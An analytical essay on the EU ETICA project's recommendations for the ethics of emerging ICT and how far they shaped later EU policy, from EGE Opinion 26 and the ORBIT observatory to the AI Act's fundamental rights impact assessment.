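Scholars and specialists supplied both the issues and the evaluations in ETICA, so the project did much of what its own governance team criticised. Users contributed through focus groups but did not define the issues. The researchers' best defence is that they wanted to stop experts from having the final say, not to exclude them, and that they offered their findings for public discussion. Even so, ETICA identified the ethical issues much more fully than it established for whom they were issues.

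Reflexivity is also hard to verify. A reviewer can see whether a proposal includes a consent form, but not whether a team has honestly questioned its assumptions. Goujon and Flick propose continuous monitoring, in which a project keeps checking whether its arrangements have led people to learn and adjust. They do not say what would count as success, and they describe their approach as work in progress. Stahl acknowledges the difficulty and leaves how to assess reflexivity to further research.

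The theory may even fail its own test, because its demand for reflexivity is itself a norm that engineers have to understand before they can accept it. Eighteen project leaders and researchers attended an EGAIS workshop in Tarragona in April 2010. One project leader said it was difficult to grasp what EGAIS meant by "context", and another asked for guidelines. EGAIS nevertheless reports that the discussion was useful to participants.

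The most practical objection is that a funder can enforce a compliance check, for example by withholding a grant until the consent forms are in order, but can hardly withhold a grant because a team has not reflected deeply enough. The final report, published on CORDIS, concedes that "ethics cannot be enforced" and that the most anyone can do is provide material to help. The proposal therefore depends on goodwill. Goujon and Flick had criticised the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's approach for assuming that people already want to be ethical, but their own remedy seems to need the same assumption, at least until funders make reflection a condition of their grants.

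Stahl's position avoids part of this difficulty. He expected ethics review to continue within a broader system, where the compliance check would still protect research participants and other measures would deal with the effects on everyone else. EGAIS's evidence suggests giving ethics experts a real part in projects from the start, as a modest first step. This would give the public less say than co-construction would, but a funder could check that it had happened.

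## What did ETICA recommend, and what did EU bodies do with it?

ETICA made five recommendations, three to policymakers and two to industry, researchers and civil society organisations. None concerns a particular technology, so the ranking had little influence on them.

Stahl explains the reasoning in his chapter of *Towards Responsible Research and Innovation in the Information and Communication Technologies*, starting from a definition of responsibility. Someone is responsible when they must answer for something to an authority, under a set of rules, and are rewarded or punished depending on the outcome. Engineers and companies answer for the technologies they make. Policymakers have the earlier task of creating the conditions in which others can take on such responsibilities.

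### Three recommendations to policymakers

ETICA first asked for a regulatory framework to support ethical impact assessment, a structured examination of a technology's likely ethical effects. It chose this form because governments already used impact assessments for the environment, privacy and equality. The framework was meant to give developers a reason to consider ethics and the tools to do so, and to address both new and familiar kinds of issue. In the home-sensor example, an assessment would have covered insurers, councils and visiting relatives while engineers could still change the design.

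Some of the framework's aims seem to come from ETICA's specialist evaluations. One was for lawmakers to think about legal solutions before problems arose, as the Budapest team had tried to do. Another was to raise awareness of animals and the environment, which hardly feature in ETICA's catalogue of ethical issues. This aim probably came from Capurro and Nagenborg. According to the final report on CORDIS, they found that academic work on computer ethics was much more centred on humans than the ethics of European institutions was.

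The second recommendation was an ICT ethics observatory, because people who develop technology are often not experts in ethics and need a place to look things up. It would be a public repository, owned by the community that used it, containing research, examples of governance and the opinions of national ethics committees. Anyone doing an ethical impact assessment could use it. The observatory would also give early warning of issues that might require legislation.

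The third recommendation was a permanent forum where civil society, industry and other interested groups could exchange views, agree on good practice and reach policymakers. Stahl wanted it because innovation might otherwise reflect only technical interests. In terms of his definition, the forum would help settle what people were responsible for achieving. But Rainey and Goujon had warned that dialogue can reproduce the assumptions of whoever organises it, and the recommendation includes no safeguard against that.

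### Two recommendations to the people who make and use ICT

ETICA asked industry, researchers and civil society organisations to build ethics into research and development. It also asked them to make the case that ethical sensitivity benefits both providers and users of ICT, to be open to issues they might not think of as ethical, such as gender and the environment, and to recognise that obeying the law is not always enough.

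The other request was for ethical reflexivity in projects. Because ethical issues depend on context, ETICA recommended that projects involve people with local knowledge and be open about what they were doing. It also recommended that teams look for issues and solutions at the same time, and keep revising their first list of issues as they worked. This recommendation was the closest to the governance team's theory and would have changed daily work the most.

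### What the list left open

Stahl ends his chapter with questions for further research, which include most of those a legislator would need to answer before acting. He asks what form the framework for assessments should take, how to create and maintain the observatory, what the forum would look like, and how to introduce and assess reflexivity.

ETICA also left open whether assessment would be compulsory. A "regulatory framework which will support" assessment could mean a legal duty or a set of templates. Among the precedents, EU law had required environmental assessments for certain large projects since the 1980s, but privacy assessments were still mostly voluntary in 2011. ETICA did not specify who would pay for an assessment, who would judge it, or whether a bad result could stop a project. Stahl's own definition of responsibility requires an authority and some reward or punishment, neither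 of which is specified in the recommendations.

The list is also vague about research funding, even though that is where the Commission could have acted most easily. The five recommendations leave out the governance team's new uses for the checklist, review panel and audit, as well as ITAS's case for ethical or social analysis when funders evaluate proposals. They cover what the EU should build, but include no changes to the Commission's evaluation criteria, no money reserved for ethics work and no requirement that a grant depend on an assessment.

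PHM-Ethics, a sister FP7 project on personal health monitoring, developed a toolbox for assessing particular technologies in their context. This was more practical than ETICA's work, which aimed to reform the system in which such assessments would take place. The toolbox complemented that work by showing what an ethical impact assessment might have contained, but it could not supply the missing legal framework.

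### The reception in Brussels, 2010 to 2012

ETICA had good access to EU institutions. Stahl presented the project in the European Parliament on 18 November 2010, at a workshop that the Commission organised and STOA co-hosted. CCSR, his research centre at De Montfort, reported that several members of the Parliament attended and that the workshop was partly meant to prepare for a high-level Commission meeting the next day. Researchers from other projects also presented, and the talks became the volume that includes Stahl's chapter.

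René von Schomberg, the Commission official who edited that volume, mentions in his introduction that ETICA had recommended specific governance structures for emerging technologies, but he does not describe or endorse them. The volume carries a notice that its views are not an official position of the Commission.

The final event, on 31 March 2011, was devoted to ETICA alone. CORDIS's *'IT for a Better Future' Workshop at the European Parliament in Brussels* announced a free five-hour meeting chaired by Malcolm Harbour, a member of the Parliament and vice-president of STOA. According to the project's final report, the speakers included the European Data Protection Supervisor, the Commission's director for the European Research Area and the head of the European Science Foundation, and the companies represented included Google and IBM. A STOA policy brief followed in May, and ETICA's website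 still lists it among the project's most important outputs. Such briefs present research to members of the Parliament without committing them to it.

ETICA and EGAIS also taught a two-day course for ethics experts and project officers in Brussels on 26 and 27 April 2011. Middlesex University's *Applied Ethics*, a research impact statement from an EGAIS partner, records that the Commission's research department had invited them. It attributes the invitation to EGAIS, so ETICA can claim only part of the credit. The University of Namur's *Ethics technologies and governance* (2012) records that a speaker from Goujon's university gave policy advice to Commission project and legal officers at a workshop on 24 April 2012. Officials evidently found the subject useful, but this doesn't show that they then handled proposals differently.

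The largest claim of influence concerns the EGE's Opinion 26, on the ethics of ICT, which was due for adoption in February 2012. Stahl and Goujon were among the first outside experts to address the group while it prepared the Opinion, and they based their talks on ETICA's findings. The final report, written before the EGE had finished its work, predicted that these findings would support the Opinion and that the Opinion would influence policy well beyond FP7.

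De Montfort later presented the influence as fact. In a case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, it claimed "direct contributions" to the Opinion. It added that the Opinion had guided ICT research policy during FP7 and become a set of underpinning principles for Horizon 2020, the funding programme that followed. Universities gain money and standing from such case studies, so they have a strong incentive to rate their influence highly. FP7 also ended in 2013, so the Opinion could have guided its policy for less than two years.

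The Commission's own descriptions of the EGE's work do not mention ETICA, though they are too brief to rule out a contribution. The European Commission's *Ethical aspects of information and communication technologies* (2012) describes an open round table at which interested parties could give the EGE data and opinions before it finished its work. *Governance of ICT Security* (2013), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes Opinion 26 as the first in which the EGE extended its analysis to ICT, covering key ethical problems, applications, new research fields and future developments. ETICA also covered these subjects, but any opinion on the ethics of ICT would have had to. The evidence therefore establishes that the EGE heard ETICA's advice, but De Montfort is the only source for the claim that the EGE used it.

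*Being proactive about the ethics of ICT*, a short CORDIS article for general readers, presents the recommendations as future measures that would improve ICT development once implemented.

### The observatory moves to Britain

The project itself took a first step towards the observatory. When it ended, it moved its descriptions of the technologies, their ethical issues and the governance proposals into a wiki, on the grounds that open access would make the content community-owned. A wiki can serve as a repository if people keep adding to it, but it can provide early warning only if someone has the job of watching for problems and someone in government has agreed to listen. ETICA's current website lists the policy brief, the project magazine and the Commission's volume as main outputs, but not the wiki.

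The idea of an observatory survived in the United Kingdom. ETICA reports that it fed many of its results into a British project on responsible innovation in ICT, funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and led by Marina Jirotka of Oxford with Stahl. The University of Oxford lists among that project's results an observatory to hold information and spread good practice. *The observatory for responsible research and innovation in ICT* (Eden, Stahl and colleagues, 2015) describes responsible innovation as a network of interlinking responsibilities whose members need knowledge to act, which is close to Stahl's argument for the ETICA observatory.

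A larger version, ORBIT, ran as an Oxford project from January 2017 to the end of 2021, again with initial funding from EPSRC. Jirotka and Stahl launched it at the House of Lords in January 2018. The University of Oxford's *ORBIT* lists policy advice, training, consultancy and project assessment among the project's services. Today ORBIT presents itself mainly as a training provider.

ORBIT is the clearest link between any ETICA recommendation and a working institution. The same researcher and the same name appear in both, and according to ETICA, its results contributed to ORBIT. But ORBIT's funder was British, and its main customers were researchers. The EU did not build the observatory ETICA had requested, and ORBIT was never the EU's early-warning service for legislation.

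### Responsible research and innovation

Responsible research and innovation had a much larger place in EU policy than the observatory did. Von Schomberg defined it in 2011 as a process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to each other, so that the research and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Stahl presented ETICA's recommendations as a way to put this into practice, and in May 2011 he took part in a Commission workshop to prepare a recommendation to member states on the subject. De Montfort claims in its REF case study that its research informed the responsible innovation theme in Horizon 2020.

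ETICA's contribution to this is hard to isolate, because many of its ideas were already in circulation. In the 2011 volume, which drew on ten projects, David Wright and colleagues outline privacy impact assessment, Kjetil Rommetveit argues for Europe-wide platforms for citizens to deliberate, and von Schomberg wants continuous public platforms instead of one-off events. The Commission could have arrived at the idea of assessments and forums without ETICA. Stahl's place at the workshop shows that the Commission consulted him, among others.

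EU support for the policy has since weakened. Von Schomberg and Böschen (2025), in *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation*, note that promoting responsible research and innovation is an operational objective of Horizon Europe, the current programme, which runs until 2027. But the Commission's proposal for 2028 to 2034 omits it from the objectives and refers instead to innovation that "facilitates societal acceptance of technologies". Von Schomberg and Böschen object that acceptance is the wrong goal. A campaign can persuade people to accept a technology, whereas responsible innovation is supposed to involve the people concerned in judging whether the technology deserves acceptance.

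Von Schomberg helped to create the policy and wants it restored, so he is not a neutral judge. The Parliament and member states can also still amend the proposal. Still, one remedy he and Böschen propose is for the EU to fund forums where people can deliberate about whether new technologies are socially desirable. This closely resembles ETICA's third recommendation, and they would probably not need to propose it if the EU had since set up a lasting forum.

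### From SHERPA to ethics by design

Stahl later coordinated SHERPA, a project on the ethics of artificial intelligence and big data for which the EU paid €2.8 million, according to De Montfort University's *DMU to lead Europe-wide computer ethics project*. In 2019, SHERPA researchers told members of the European Parliament that universally recognised guidelines would make AI development more responsible, according to the university's *Researchers advise European Parliament on responsible AI development*.

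On 23 March 2021, ten years after ETICA's event with STOA, SHERPA and two other projects held an online conference with STOA. They timed it to precede the Commission's proposal for a law on AI. Stahl asked the first panel what governance structures would give people an incentive to develop ethical AI, a question ETICA had left unanswered in 2011. According to the Parliament's account (Epthinktank, 2021), a closing speaker said the discussions had shown the importance of working with end-users.

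In November of that year the Commission published guidance for researchers, *Ethics by Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*. It translates broad principles such as fairness and human agency into tasks for each stage of a system's development. This is close to what ETICA meant by building ethics into research, but the guidance is far more detailed and usable. Stahl helped to review it, and Brey, who had criticised ETICA's method in 2012, was one of its two authors. Their involvement is documented, but it came through a decade of further projects, and the idea of designing values into technology predates ETICA. The guidance creates no new obligations for researchers.

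### Impact assessment and the AI Act

The EU continued to fund research on ethical impact assessment after ETICA, including SATORI, another FP7 project with the term in its full name. Søraker and Brey's *Ethics Assessment in Different Fields* (2015), written for SATORI, examines how people assess the ethics of information technology. *Ethical & Legal Impact Assessments, and Citizen Participation in Technology* (2025), a policy brief from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, recommends involving citizens in such assessments.

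The nearest thing in EU law is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act of 2024. It applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI systems, and to firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, they must describe how they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and how people will oversee it. They must then notify a public authority of the results. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to December 2027 at the latest.

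The AI Act's assessment resembles ETICA's first recommendation, and the duty to identify the affected groups matches one of the governance team's four questions, for whom something is an issue. But the differences are large. The assessment covers only AI, and it falls on the organisation that uses a system, when the developer has already made most of the design choices, whereas ETICA wanted developers to do the work early. The assessment is also limited to fundamental rights, a narrower subject than ethics.

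There is also no documented link. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not include the assessment, which the Parliament added during the negotiations. Stahl's ideas could conceivably have reached lawmakers through STOA, which belongs to the Parliament, but lawmakers had closer models in data protection law, which has required impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018.

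### Does ethics get in the way of law?

Some legal scholars doubt that the EU should rely so heavily on ethics. Van Dijk, Gutwirth and Casiraghi use the word "ethification" for the spread of ethics committees, expert groups and guidelines from medicine into the governance of ICT, especially AI. They argue that this work sometimes marks the boundary between ethics and law and sometimes obscures it, and they are concerned with how this affects law. A legislature passes laws in public and courts can enforce them, whereas an expert group can write principles that look like rules without either safeguard. A company may also prefer a code of ethics to a statute because nobody can sue over it.

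ETICA has a partial answer, since it insisted that law and ethics differ and accepted that only law is enforceable. The observatory would also have sensibly kept the two apart, with ethicists warning of problems early and legislators deciding whether to act.

The first recommendation is harder to defend because it puts ethical assessment inside a regulatory framework without specifying which parts would be binding. Critics object to this kind of uncertainty. De Montfort's case study goes further and calls the EGE's opinions "soft law", although the group only advises the Commission.

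The AI Act avoids much of this confusion by focusing on legal rights, but this leaves out some of ETICA's concerns. A council that used a high-risk AI system to decide which older people needed home visits would have to consider discrimination and privacy, but not the possibility that a daughter stops visiting because an app reports that all is well, since she would be infringing nobody's rights.
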